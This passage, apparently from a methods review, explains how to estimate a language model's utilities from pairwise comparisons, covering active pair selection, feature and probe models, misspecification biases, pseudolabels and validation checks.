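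Suppose $\omega = 0.5$ and the researcher collects 10,000 responses on 500 outcomes, so that each outcome appears in 40 of them. Predicting an outcome's utility from the features alone gives a standard error of about 0.5, and estimating it from the outcome's own comparisons alone gives a standard error of 0.35. The best combination puts two thirds of the weight on the comparisons and has a standard error of 0.29. With 720 responses per outcome, as in *Utility Engineering*, the features would hardly matter because the comparisons would get 97% of the weight.

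### Choosing pairs with features

Bergström and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing pairs, called GURO (Greedy Uncertainty Reduction for Ordering). After each answer, the program refits the model and picks the pair with the largest value of

$$p(1-p)\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the gap. Multiplying it by $p(1-p)$ gives approximately the standard error of the predicted choice probability, so GURO selects the pair whose probability is least certain. The rule comes from a bound on the ordering error, the share of pairs in the wrong order. If choices follow Bradley–Terry and the features determine the utilities, the bound falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, at a rate that depends mainly on the largest value of this product.

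Expected information gain ranks pairs by $p(1-p)v$, where $v$ is the variance of the gap, while GURO in effect ranks them by $[p(1-p)]^2v$. To rank above an evenly split pair, a pair that the model splits 90% to 10% needs 2.8 times the variance under information gain and 7.7 times under GURO. GURO therefore gives more priority to close pairs, which a ranking is most likely to get wrong.

GURO would fill a batch with copies of one pair, because its choice changes only after a new answer. A variant called BayesGURO estimates the uncertainty from a small random sample of plausible weights, so its choice varies even before new answers arrive. BayesGURO is therefore more practical for language model studies.

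### How well the hybrid model orders items

The first experiment used 200 chest X-rays, each described by 35 features, and simulated answers about which of two X-rays showed an older person. The answers followed the feature model exactly. Over 2,000 comparisons, GURO and BayesGURO produced better orderings than random pairs or BALD, a rule based on expected information gain. BALD improved about as fast at first but then levelled off, probably because it avoided pairs with noisy answers.

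The other three experiments used recorded human judgments.

| Items | Question | Number of items | Features | Recorded judgments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Versions of one image | Which is more distorted? | 100 | 63 | 27,730 |
| Political advertisements | Which is more negative about an opponent? | 935 | 162 | 9,528 |
| Photographs of actors | Who looks older? | 6,072 | 75 | 110,349 |

Bergström and colleagues computed the features with existing image and text models and tested each method on a held-out 10% of the judgments. For the distorted images, the features were sufficient and the selection rule made only a modest difference. For the advertisements and photographs, models that used only the features improved quickly, then leveled off. TrueSkill, which uses no features, improved slowly but steadily. The hybrid models improved as quickly as the feature models and didn't level off.

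The hybrid also helped when the researchers chose pairs at random or with BALD, so much of the gain came from the utility model rather than from GURO. The hybrid did little harm when the features were useless. When the features came from running photographs through an untrained network, the pure feature models failed to order the items, while the hybrid did about as well as TrueSkill.

In another test, the researchers started with 3,000 photographs and added 3,072 more after 10,000 comparisons. The feature model's error barely rose, TrueSkill's rose sharply, and the hybrid's rose moderately because it had no corrections yet for the new photographs. A researcher adding outcomes to an existing list could expect a similar benefit if the new outcomes resemble the old ones. When Bergström and colleagues trained on X-rays of the younger half of a sample, every method did worse on the older half.

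These experiments measured the order of items, not the sizes of the gaps between them. The programs could choose only from pairs that people had already judged, which made the selection rules more alike than they would be in a new study.

### What theory guarantees for linear utilities

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies which feature-based utilities can be learned from a reasonable number of comparisons. Each utility is a weighted sum of $m$ known features between 0 and 1, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The paper distinguishes passive querying, where pairs come from a distribution the researcher doesn't control, from active querying, where the researcher can construct any pair. It also treats predicting the better outcome of a pair and recovering the weights as separate goals.

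| Querying and aim | No noise | Bradley–Terry noise |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, predict the better outcome | Always possible | Possible if the pairs are spread out well enough |
| Passive, recover the weights | Impossible for some distributions of pairs | Possible if the feature differences vary in every direction |
| Active, recover the weights | Possible with few queries | Possible by repeating each query |

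Passive prediction without noise requires on the order of $(m+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ pairs, where $m$ is the number of features, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With 20 features and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this is about 460 pairs, up to a constant factor. With noise, no such guarantee holds for every distribution, because all the pairs might be so close that the answers are nearly random. Ge and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming that the features are well spread and that the noise satisfies the Tsybakov condition, which limits how often nearly even pairs occur.

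Recovering the weights can be impossible without noise. If one outcome in every pair is better on every feature, the model always chooses it, whatever the weights are. Bradley–Terry noise helps because how often the model chooses each outcome depends on the gap between their utilities. Passive maximum likelihood then recovers the weights to within a distance $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $(m+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ responses.

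Active querying without noise works by binary search. Each query cuts the range of possible weights roughly in half along one direction, so the total is of order $m\log(\sqrt m/\varepsilon)$. For 20 features and a distance of 0.01, this is about 150 queries. With noise, the method repeats each query and takes the majority answer, and the stated bound on responses is of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(p_0-\tfrac12)^2},\qquad p_0=F\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{m-1}}\right),$$

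where $F$ is the choice probability as a function of the gap. Ge and colleagues conclude that active querying needs far fewer responses than passive querying under Bradley–Terry noise too. Their bound doesn't support this. Under Bradley–Terry, $p_0$ exceeds one half by only about $\varepsilon/(4\sqrt{m-1})$, so the bound grows as $m/\varepsilon^2$, just as the passive one does. The proven advantage of active querying is therefore clearest for a model that always gives the same answer.

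The method also requires writing outcomes with whatever features it selects. That is easy for amounts of money, but nobody knows how to write a sentence with a specific embedding. A study with a fixed list of outcomes can choose only among pairs from that list, as GURO does.

### Probes on a model's own activations

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities of this kind but did not present them as a way to save queries. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, to predict each outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance, using the same weights for every outcome. They report results for three Llama models with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance for small models and approached that of utilities fitted separately for each outcome for the largest.

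They take this as evidence that large models represent utilities internally. It is much weaker evidence that probes would save queries, because they trained the probes on the same preference data as the separate utilities and didn't report accuracy with fewer comparisons. A layer of a large model also has thousands of activations, so a probe has more weights than there are outcomes and could reproduce almost any set of utilities for the 500 outcomes. Success on held-out pairs doesn't rule this out, since both outcomes in a held-out pair can appear in other pairs used for training. Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy also slightly inflates the reported accuracy.

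A stronger test is whether a probe can predict utilities for outcomes it was not trained on. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to set the ridge penalty and tested on another 1,000. The test utilities came from a separate run. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured utilities.

| Model | New tasks | Tasks from a topic left out of training |
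|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Both probes did better than probes on a text embedding, so the activations contain information about preferences that the embedding doesn't capture. The probes save queries on new tasks, but their predictions are rough. If utilities are spread evenly over 10 units of log-odds, a correlation of 0.867 leaves a typical error of 1.4 units. About six responses to random pairs would give a similar error, and about 13 would match the Qwen probe. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, measured utilities correlated at 0.94 across runs with about 15 comparisons per task. If the measured utilities here are as repeatable, noise in them explains only a little of the prediction error.

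So a probe's prediction is most useful as a starting point for a new outcome, or when a rough ranking is enough. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also uses probes, but to spread preference labels across data for fine-tuning.

### When the features are wrong

A feature model can produce the regularity that a study set out to test. Suppose a language model values $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 at 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, so it is indifferent between the three largest amounts. The best-fitting straight line in the logarithm of the amount gives values of 0.4, 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.4. This fit predicts that the language model chooses $100,000 over $10,000 62% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Every fitted gap between neighbouring amounts is 0.5, so a reader would conclude that the language model values each tenfold increase equally.

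The same problem affects exchange rates between lives in different countries. If the features include the number of lives but not the country, the fit gives lives in every country the same value. If they include the country but give every country the same slope, the exchange rate can't change with the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues could check their curves because they had a separate utility for each quantity, and they excluded goods whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. They couldn't have done this check if they had fitted the curves directly. Similarly, a study that fits utilities with a probe can't use the fact that those utilities are well-behaved as evidence that the model represents them internally.

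With enough data, the hybrid model reveals such errors. In the money example, the corrections would be −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4, and their arch shape shows that the curve bends. But with 10 responses per outcome, $\bar I = 0.2$ and a penalty corresponding to $\omega = 0.5$, the fit shrinks each correction to about a third of its true size. The peak of 0.6 becomes 0.2, which is well within the sampling error. The fitted utilities therefore reflect the assumed curve more when a researcher asks fewer questions.

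## How the choice of pairs can bias the fitted utilities

Even without features, fitting utilities assumes that one set of utilities can reproduce all the choice probabilities. If no such set exists, the utility model is misspecified, and the fitted utilities depend on which pairs the researcher asked about. Collecting more answers to the same pairs doesn't remove this dependence.

### Three outcomes that don't fit on one scale

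Suppose a language model chooses A over B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), B over C 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), and A over C 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). The majority choices agree with the order A, B, C. But if A's utility is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, then A's has to be 2 above C's, so no utilities match all three log-odds. The table shows the least-squares fits to the log-odds when the researcher has unlimited responses to each queried pair.

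| Pairs queried | Fitted gap, A over B | Fitted gap, B over C | Fitted gap, A over C | Fitted order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1 | 1 | 2 | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | B, A, C |
| A–B and A–C | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A, B, C |

If the researcher leaves out A–B, the fit ranks B above A, although the model chooses A over B almost three times as often as the reverse. The fit matches the answers perfectly with any two pairs, so the researcher can't detect the problem from those answers alone. With all three pairs, the fit is a compromise that predicts 62% for A over B and 73% for A over C, whereas the observed rates are 73% and 62%. Maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry gives the same utilities here as least squares.

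The number of repeats matters too. If the researcher asks about A and C $w$ times as often as about each of the other pairs, the least-squares gap between A and C is

$$\frac{2+w}{1+2w}.$$

This equals 1 when $w = 1$ and 0.57 when $w = 10$. The extra repeats change the value the estimate converges to, whereas under a correct choice model they would only make the estimate more precise.

### What the fit converges to

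Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this result. Let $p$ be the true probability that the language model chooses $x$ over $y$ and $r$ the probability that the fitted utilities predict. The expected loss from one response, meaning the negative log-likelihood, is

$$-p\log r-(1-p)\log(1-r) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,r).$$

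The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the utilities. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,r)$ is zero when the prediction is right and grows as it gets worse. With enough data, maximum likelihood therefore finds the utilities that minimize

$$\sum_{\{x,y\}} q_{xy}\,D(p_{xy}\,\|\,r_{xy}),$$

where $q_{xy}$ is the share of all responses that went to the pair. If some utilities reproduce every probability, they minimize this sum whatever the shares are. Otherwise the shares decide which errors the fit tolerates, and a pair with a share of zero has no influence at all.

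Pukdee and colleagues checked this on two sets of simulated comparisons among 16 items. The first set followed the Bradley–Terry model. For the second, they changed the probabilities so that no utilities could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting utilities the same. The fitted utilities approached the same values for both sets. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the first set, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the second.

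Active selection changes the shares on purpose, so it can change the result. One simple kind of misspecification is a language model that sometimes picks at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this because models facing hard ethical choices sometimes refuse to decide or announce that they are choosing randomly. If this happens in a share $\alpha$ of answers, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ becomes

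$$\frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the utilities of 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 10 units. When two outcomes are close, the log-odds of the answers are about 0.9 times the utility gap, so a Bradley–Terry fit to close pairs alone gives a scale about 9 units long. When two outcomes are far apart, the model still chooses the better one at most 95% of the time. Random pairs include many of these distant comparisons, and fitting them shrinks the whole scale to about 6 units. One study could therefore estimate preferences 50% stronger than another study of the same language model, even with no sampling error in either.

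A uniform stretch like this does not change exchange rates, because it multiplies the gaps and the slopes by the same factor. It does affect any measure of how decisive a model is, as well as comparisons between studies that selected their pairs differently.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes when the training pairs differ from the pairs to be predicted. They fitted scores to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of preferences between written replies, then tested all four fits on pairs from one of those datasets. Accuracy was 82.2% when the training pairs came from the same dataset as the test pairs, 78.4% when they came from a second dataset, and 74.0% and 74.8% for the other two, which focus on safety. They attribute the two lowest figures partly to weak connectivity between the safety comparisons and the test pairs. The datasets may also differ in how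 their labelers judged, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pair choice.

### One scale is too few for several language models

In nearly all their tests, Chawla and colleagues rejected a single scale with the same kind of noise for every item. They propose that a language model has several scales, each consistent in itself, and uses one or another on each occasion. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: kayak, mug, horse; mug, horse, kayak; and horse, kayak, mug. It then chooses the kayak over the mug, the mug over the horse, and the horse over the kayak, each two times in three. If a researcher omits the comparison of horse and kayak, the fitted utilities put the kayak first, 1.39 units above the horse. Omitting kayak and mug instead puts the mug first, and omitting mug and horse puts the horse first.

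To test the idea, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales, each with its own weight and its own rate of random answers. They counted the scales so that those with small weights added little to the total. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, eight had one scale by this count and a ninth had 1.1. Another four fits, all with more than one scale, had not converged properly. The remaining 15 combinations had roughly two to five scales.

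City populations show how this can affect a sparse study. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the largest component of the mixture ranks Denver 41st among 50 cities, but two others with a combined weight of 41% rank it third. It is actually the 19th largest city in the United States. Suppose for simplicity that the largest component has the remaining 59% of the weight and that the model answers decisively within each component. The model then chooses Denver over any city between those two positions about 41% of the time, so a study that compares Denver only with cities near one end of that range will place it just below them, whichever end it uses.

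The mixture also predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single scale in most cases, and it improved predictions most on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. On jokes and city populations, it improved them little or not at all, even though many of those fits had several scales. Finding several scales is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has several sets of preferences. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns and that they have no independent evidence for the individual scales. The evidence against a single scale is stronger than the evidence for the mixture. All of this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

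### What survives under a weaker assumption

A researcher could respond by making weaker assumptions. In *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) drop utilities and assume only strong stochastic transitivity. This means the outcomes can be ranked so that an outcome's chance of being chosen never falls when its opponent is replaced by a lower-ranked one. They aim to estimate the choice probability for every pair, including pairs nobody queried.

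Under Bradley–Terry, unlimited responses to the edges of any connected graph are enough. Under the weaker assumption they often aren't. Suppose the higher-ranked outcome always wins, and a group of outcomes sits together in the ranking. If the researcher compared none of them with each other, reversing their order changes no answer to any queried pair. Let $a$ be the size of the largest set of outcomes with no comparisons inside it. Let $b$ be the largest product of the sizes of two groups with no comparisons between them. The worst-case mean squared error of the probabilities is then at least

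$$\frac{1}{4N^2}\max\{a(a-1),\ b\},$$

however many responses the researcher collects. For 500 outcomes in a star, 499 have never met each other, and the bound is 0.25. A researcher who predicted 50% for every pair would do no worse. For a ring, or for two groups of 250 joined by a single pair, the bound is about 0.06.

These are worst cases, in which the outcomes occupy the least helpful positions on the graph. Pananjady and colleagues show that assigning outcomes to positions at random avoids most of the problem. Their methods begin by ranking outcomes by the share of comparisons they won, and the mean squared error is at most of order

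$$\frac1N\sum_x \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_x}},$$

where $d_x$ is the degree of outcome $x$. In a regular graph this is $1/\sqrt d$, so halving the bound takes four times the degree. For the general case, the proof uses two independent random assignments, although one did almost as well in simulations.

This formula depends only on the degrees. Suppose a long list of outcomes is split at random into two halves, and every pair within each half is compared but no pair across the halves. The estimates are still good, because each half resembles the whole and an outcome's record within its half indicates its rank fairly well. A graph in which half the outcomes form a chain gives poor estimates, however many comparisons the other half has.

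Shuffling the outcomes before placing them on a graph is easy and gives a fixed design this protection. Active selection loses it because earlier answers determine which outcomes are compared. A design that compares gifts mostly with gifts loses it too. The guarantee also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which the language models in Chawla and colleagues' study violated.

### Active learning with the wrong response model

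In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) measured how a wrong assumption about people's choices affects a study that selects its questions actively. They simulated people, not language models. Each simulated person chose between candidates for some benefit, described by five features, and had a true weight for each feature. The program assumed that choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and selected questions by expected information gain. The simulated people did follow that model, except when they were undecided because the features conflicted or hardly differed. In those cases, they chose in one of three other ways. The researchers ran each version with 40 sets of true weights until the estimates settled.

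| How undecided people chose | Average loss in decisions | Worst-case loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| By similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst available candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest single loss as a share of the largest such difference. The estimated weights were much less accurate than one would expect from the average loss, with errors between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible. In 38 of the 40 runs, relying on their most important feature made people seem to care about it even more than they did. Favouring candidates like themselves shifted people's estimated weights towards their own features in 35 runs.

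A study can therefore predict most choices well and still get the trade-offs wrong. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which a person would exchange one feature for another, much like the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. Once the researcher averages the two orders, a language model that always answers "A" when undecided resembles the coin-toss version. Flanigan and Si did not run the same test with randomly chosen questions, so their results don't show how much of the error came from active selection.

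In another of their experiments, people could report that they were undecided, and one version of the program discarded those reports. With a moderately high threshold for a decisive answer, that version's total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.62 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.012 for a program that used the reports. Undecided answers come from particular kinds of pairs, so discarding them doesn't remove answers at random. A researcher who drops a language model's refusals has the same problem, and active selection may keep choosing the pairs that produce them.

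### Utilities spread too far when responses are few

Some biases arise even when the choice model is exactly right. Suppose the model chooses the kayak over the mug with a true probability of 0.8, a gap of 1.39. In 20 responses, two extra wins for the kayak raise the fitted gap to 2.20, while two fewer lower it only to 0.85. Lucky and unlucky samples are about equally common, but the lucky ones move the estimate further. Leaving aside samples in which one outcome wins every time and the estimate is infinite, the average fitted gap is too wide by approximately

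$$\frac{2p-1}{2n\,p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.09 for 20 responses and 0.38 for five.

In a full study, the same effect stretches the whole scale. For 500 outcomes spread evenly over 10 units, a similar approximation gives a stretch of about 0.16 times the variance of a typical gap. With 20 responses per pair, the scale is about 0.5% too long at degree 36 and about 2% too long at degree 10. With a single response per pair at degree 36, it is roughly 10% too long. It is therefore risky to compare the decisiveness of two language models when one study collected far more responses than the other.

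### When luck decides the next pair

Active selection adds to this spread because chance affects which outcomes are compared. Educational researchers encountered the problem in comparative judgement, in which judges compare students' work two pieces at a time and a program fits a Bradley–Terry scale. They usually report scale separation reliability, an estimate of the share of the variance in the fitted scores that reflects true differences. Studies of adaptive versions, which pair work of similar apparent quality, had reported very high reliability from few comparisons.

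Bramley and Wheadon (2015) tested these claims by simulation in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*. They found that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic, which could exceed 0.8 even for random data.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the judges toss a coin for every comparison, so all the true utilities are equal. Each outcome has $m$ comparisons with one response each and wins $k$ of them. For small gaps, the fitted utility is approximately

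$$\hat u_x \approx \text{average } \hat u \text{ of the opponents} + 4\left(\frac{k}{m}-\frac12\right).$$

With random pairs, the fitted utilities of an outcome's opponents average about zero. With 20 comparisons per outcome, the fitted utilities have a variance of about 0.2, all of it noise. With adaptive pairs, an outcome that has won often by chance is paired with others that have too, so its opponents also have positive fitted utilities. If the opponents' average is a fraction $\rho$ of the outcome's own utility, every fitted utility grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. Software that computes the error from each outcome's 20 comparisons still reports an error variance of 0.2. It counts the rest of the variance as true differences, which gives a reliability of $1-(1-\rho)^2$.

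| Opponents' average as a fraction of own utility ($\rho$) | Variance of fitted utilities | Reported reliability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.84 |

Hamilton and Tawn (2024) report in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that concern about inflated reliability led one assessment platform, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and another, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. They regard these decisions as a loss, because adaptive pairing extracts more information from each comparison. Even when the reliability is inflated, the ranking can be at least as good as a random design would have given.

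For a language model with strong preferences, the effect is small, because true differences largely determine which outcomes look similar. It matters more when a study compares such a model to one whose preferences may have broken down. At degree 36 with 20 responses per pair and $\rho = 0.6$, the fitted utilities of a model that answered at random would have a reliability of 0.84 but a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so the fit would predict nearly every choice to be close to even. Reporting the standard deviation alongside the reliability would make this visible.

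Pair selection can also preserve an early mistake. If an outcome that belongs at the end of the scale is placed in the middle by chance, it gets many more comparisons, which correct the error. If an outcome is placed too far out by chance, it may have no other outcomes near it. The filter in *Utility Engineering* then doesn't select it, and the error remains. The errors left at the end of a study therefore tend to be outcomes placed too far from the middle.

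### Pseudolabels

The optional last step in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure goes further by adding pseudolabels, which are confident predictions from the current fit that the program treats as observed responses. For example, if the fit predicts that the language model would choose the horse over the mug 97% of the time, the program might add 20 responses in that proportion. This requires no additional queries, but it adds no new information about the language model, because the predictions came from answers already in the data.

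Suppose early answers put the mug's utility 1 unit too low, with a Fisher information of 20, and later answers with the same information give the right value. Weighting the two equally halves the error to 0.5. But suppose that between the two batches the program adds pseudolabels for 100 pairs involving the mug, each counted as 20 responses split 97% to 3%. These add an information of 58 in favour of the mistaken value, so the error after the later answers is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The pseudolabels also lower the reported standard error from 0.16 to 0.10, which makes the utility look more precise even though it is less accurate. Recomputing the pseudolabels after each fit would move the estimate towards the right value, but only gradually.

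Rounding the predictions makes the problem worse. Suppose the evidence about a pair is equivalent to 19 wins in 20, which gives a utility gap of 2.9. If the program treats the predicted win as certain and adds 20 wins, the gap grows to 3.7. Another 20 raise it to 4.1, even though the language model has answered no new questions. Wider gaps push more pairs over the threshold for a confident prediction, so the next round produces more pseudolabels.

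Pseudolabels can also hide misspecification. In the example with A, B and C, a fit to A–B and B–C predicts that the model chooses A over C 88% of the time. If the program uses this prediction as a pseudolabel and never queries the model on A–C, the researcher won't learn that the true figure is 62%. It is safer to use pseudolabels to choose which pairs to compare, but leave them out of the final fit.

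### Random pairs, weights and penalties

Reserving part of the budget for random pairs addresses several of these biases. In the example where the language model picks at random 10% of the time, the fitted scale was about 9 units long with close pairs alone and about 6 with random pairs. Making a fifth of the pairs random brings it below 7, because pairs far apart in utility strongly affect its length. The result then depends less on the selection rule, but it is further from the true length of 10. To recover the true length, the researcher has to add the rate of random answers to the choice model. Estimating that rate requires pairs far apart in utility, which the random share also supplies.

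Random pairs reduce the inflated reliability but don't eliminate it. If $\rho$ is 0.5, making a fifth of each outcome's opponents random lowers $\rho$ to 0.4 and the reported reliability of pure noise from 0.75 to 0.64.

Reweighting instead estimates a chosen target, such as the utilities that a study of every pair would have produced. The researcher divides each response's weight by the probability that its pair would be selected, so that rarely chosen pairs count for more. A pair with no chance of selection has no response to reweight, so this method doesn't work with a strict filter. Even when some pairs are random, reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a program draws 80% of its pairs from the closest tenth and 20% from the whole list. A distant pair then gets 41 times the weight of a close one. By the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample,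 9,000 pairs are equivalent to about 2,000 equally weighted ones, only slightly more than the 1,800 drawn from the whole list. Reweighting towards every pair would also be the wrong correction if the aim is to predict choices between close outcomes.

Penalties reduce the extra spread that small samples cause in fitted utilities, but the usual ones can fail when selection is adaptive. Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each, using either random pairs or a Swiss system. They ran 1,000 simulations for each pairing method with each of three distributions of utilities. All four penalties they tested greatly reduced the bias with random pairs, but only one worked with the Swiss system.

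The failure is easiest to see with the penalty that seems to be most common in comparative judgement. If an outcome wins $k$ of its $m$ comparisons, this penalty adds $0.3\,(1-2k/m)$ to its wins. Under a Swiss system, a very good outcome is compared with other strong outcomes and may win only 12 of 20, so the penalty subtracts just 0.06 of a win. The penalty that worked replaces $k/m$ with the predicted chance of beating an average member of the whole list. If that chance is 95%, it subtracts 0.27 of a win from the same outcome. In effect, the penalty that worked adds a small fraction of a win to both sides of every pair, including pairs that nobody compared.

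Penalties of this kind don't correct misspecification. If the researcher queries only A–C and B–C in the earlier example, a ridge penalty of any strength narrows the gap between A and B but leaves B ahead. Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap correction, which simulates new data from the fitted utilities, refits the utilities to those data and uses the average shift to estimate the bias. This removed most of the bias in their simulations under both pairing methods, but it doesn't correct misspecification either, because the simulated answers follow the assumed choice model even where the language model's answers don't. In a language model study, the researcher would also have to rerun the selection rule inside each simulation.

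## Checking a fit made from few pairs

Most of these biases can't be seen in the fitted utilities, so a researcher has to test for them. Some tests have to be planned before the first query, because they need pairs that are withheld from the selection rule.

### Before the first query

The researcher first draws held-out pairs at random from all possible pairs and keeps the selection rule from choosing them. For 500 outcomes, reserving 5% sets aside 6,237 pairs and still leaves each outcome about 474 possible opponents. Only the reserved pairs that the researcher asks about require responses. Asking about 500 of them measures an accuracy near 95% with a standard error of about one percentage point. At 20 responses per pair, this adds 10,000 responses to the 179,300 that *Utility Engineering* collected per model.

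Setting pairs aside after active selection is worse because their answers have already influenced which other pairs the program chose. These pairs also mostly contain outcomes with similar utilities, so their answers are hard to predict even from perfect utilities.

Cross-validation on the queried pairs has the same drawbacks after active selection. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, uses five-fold cross-validation, predicting each fifth of the pairs from a fit to the other four fifths. This works well when the pairs are a random sample. The film study also set pass marks for its main reliability checks before the analysis, so they could not be chosen to suit the results.

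### The graph after the last batch

When selection ends, the researcher checks that the graph is connected and that the answers satisfy Ford's condition. If either check fails, some of the gaps between utilities come from the penalty or from the point where the fitting program stopped.

The smallest degree, meaning the fewest opponents any outcome has, also affects precision. In a study where most outcomes have 36 opponents, an outcome with five has about twice the usual standard error in its gap to a typical outcome. Comparing that outcome with more opponents reduces the error and takes few extra comparisons. When new comparisons aren't possible, a researcher can drop the outcome. Fang and colleagues pruned low-degree items from three real datasets before comparing fitting algorithms. In the tennis dataset, this left 1,103 of about 1,800 players.

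Even when every option appears in many pairs, a single pair may be all that connects two groups of options. A program can check for this by deleting each pair in turn and testing whether the graph stays connected. If it doesn't, every difference in fitted utility between the two groups depends on the answers to that one pair.

### Accuracy by size of gap

The next check is accuracy on the held-out pairs. Suppose again that 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 10 units of log-odds and that choices follow Bradley–Terry. The researcher asks about each held-out pair 20 times, counts a prediction as correct if it matches the majority, and counts an even split as half correct. The table compares the true utilities with two fits, whose standard errors per gap are 0.12 and 0.5.

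| Fitted gap | Share of random pairs | True utilities | Error 0.12 | Error 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 0.5 | 10% | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| 1 to 2 | 17% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98% |
| Over 2 | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All random pairs | 100% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Overall accuracy depends mostly on easy pairs, so although the second fit has four times the error of the first, its accuracy is only 1.5 points lower, a difference that 500 held-out pairs can barely detect. Testing only on selected pairs can make a good fit look bad. If the outcomes in each selected pair are at most 0.65 units apart, which is typical for the percentile filter in this example, the better fit scores only 74%. Most of its misses come from noise in the held-out answers, since even the true utilities would score about 75%.

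The two fits differ most in the row for gaps of 0.5 to 1, but 500 random pairs include only about 46 with gaps in that range. The researcher can go back to the reserved pairs and ask the model about all of those with a fitted gap in the range, about 580 pairs. This measures the accuracy to within 1 to 1.5 percentage points, enough to tell 94% from 86%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how close the predicted probabilities are to the true ones, so the researcher should compare the average predicted and observed shares in each row. In the earlier example where the language model picks at random 10% of the time, a fit to close pairs predicts that it will choose the better of two outcomes six units apart 99.5% of the time. The true figure is 95%, but predicting either figure gives the same accuracy because both favor the better outcome.

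Mazeika and colleagues always evaluate on random held-out pairs, so their 92.0% for GPT-4o should be compared with the bottom row of the table. That figure is lower than the 96% in the example, even though GPT-4o appears to be much more decisive than the simulated model, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the missing 8%. The rest may come from preferences that don't fit on one scale, or from pairs that count as evenly split because GPT-4o always answers "A".

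### Zhou and Ackerman's 28 fits

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of the pairs as a test set before each fit and used active selection on the remaining 95%. The test sets contained 459 to 701 pairs. The study covered seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving some number of people of a given religion, saving some number of animals of a given species, saving some number of people from a given country, and policy proposals.

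| Outcomes | Number | Mean held-out accuracy | Lowest of seven models | Mean correlation of utility with number saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Religions | 168 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.9994 |
| Animals | 156 | 0.937 | 0.916 | 1.0000 |
| Countries | 150 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 1.0000 |
| Policies | 136 | 0.921 | 0.889 | – |

The mean accuracy over all 28 fits was 0.944. The lowest, 0.889, is more than two standard errors (about 0.015 each) above the study's threshold of 0.85. Some of the accuracy probably comes from easy pairs. The religion outcomes range from one person saved to 1,000, so many random pairs differ greatly in the number saved. A useful baseline would be the accuracy of a rule that always picks the outcome that saves more people.

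The last column comes from a second check. For each religion, species or country, Zhou and Ackerman computed the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility. The mean was 0.9998 and the lowest average for any model and domain was 0.9979, so the fits almost always gave a higher utility to saving more. This check would expose a fit that misplaced many outcomes, but it can't test whether the fit ranks different countries correctly, because each correlation covers only one country.

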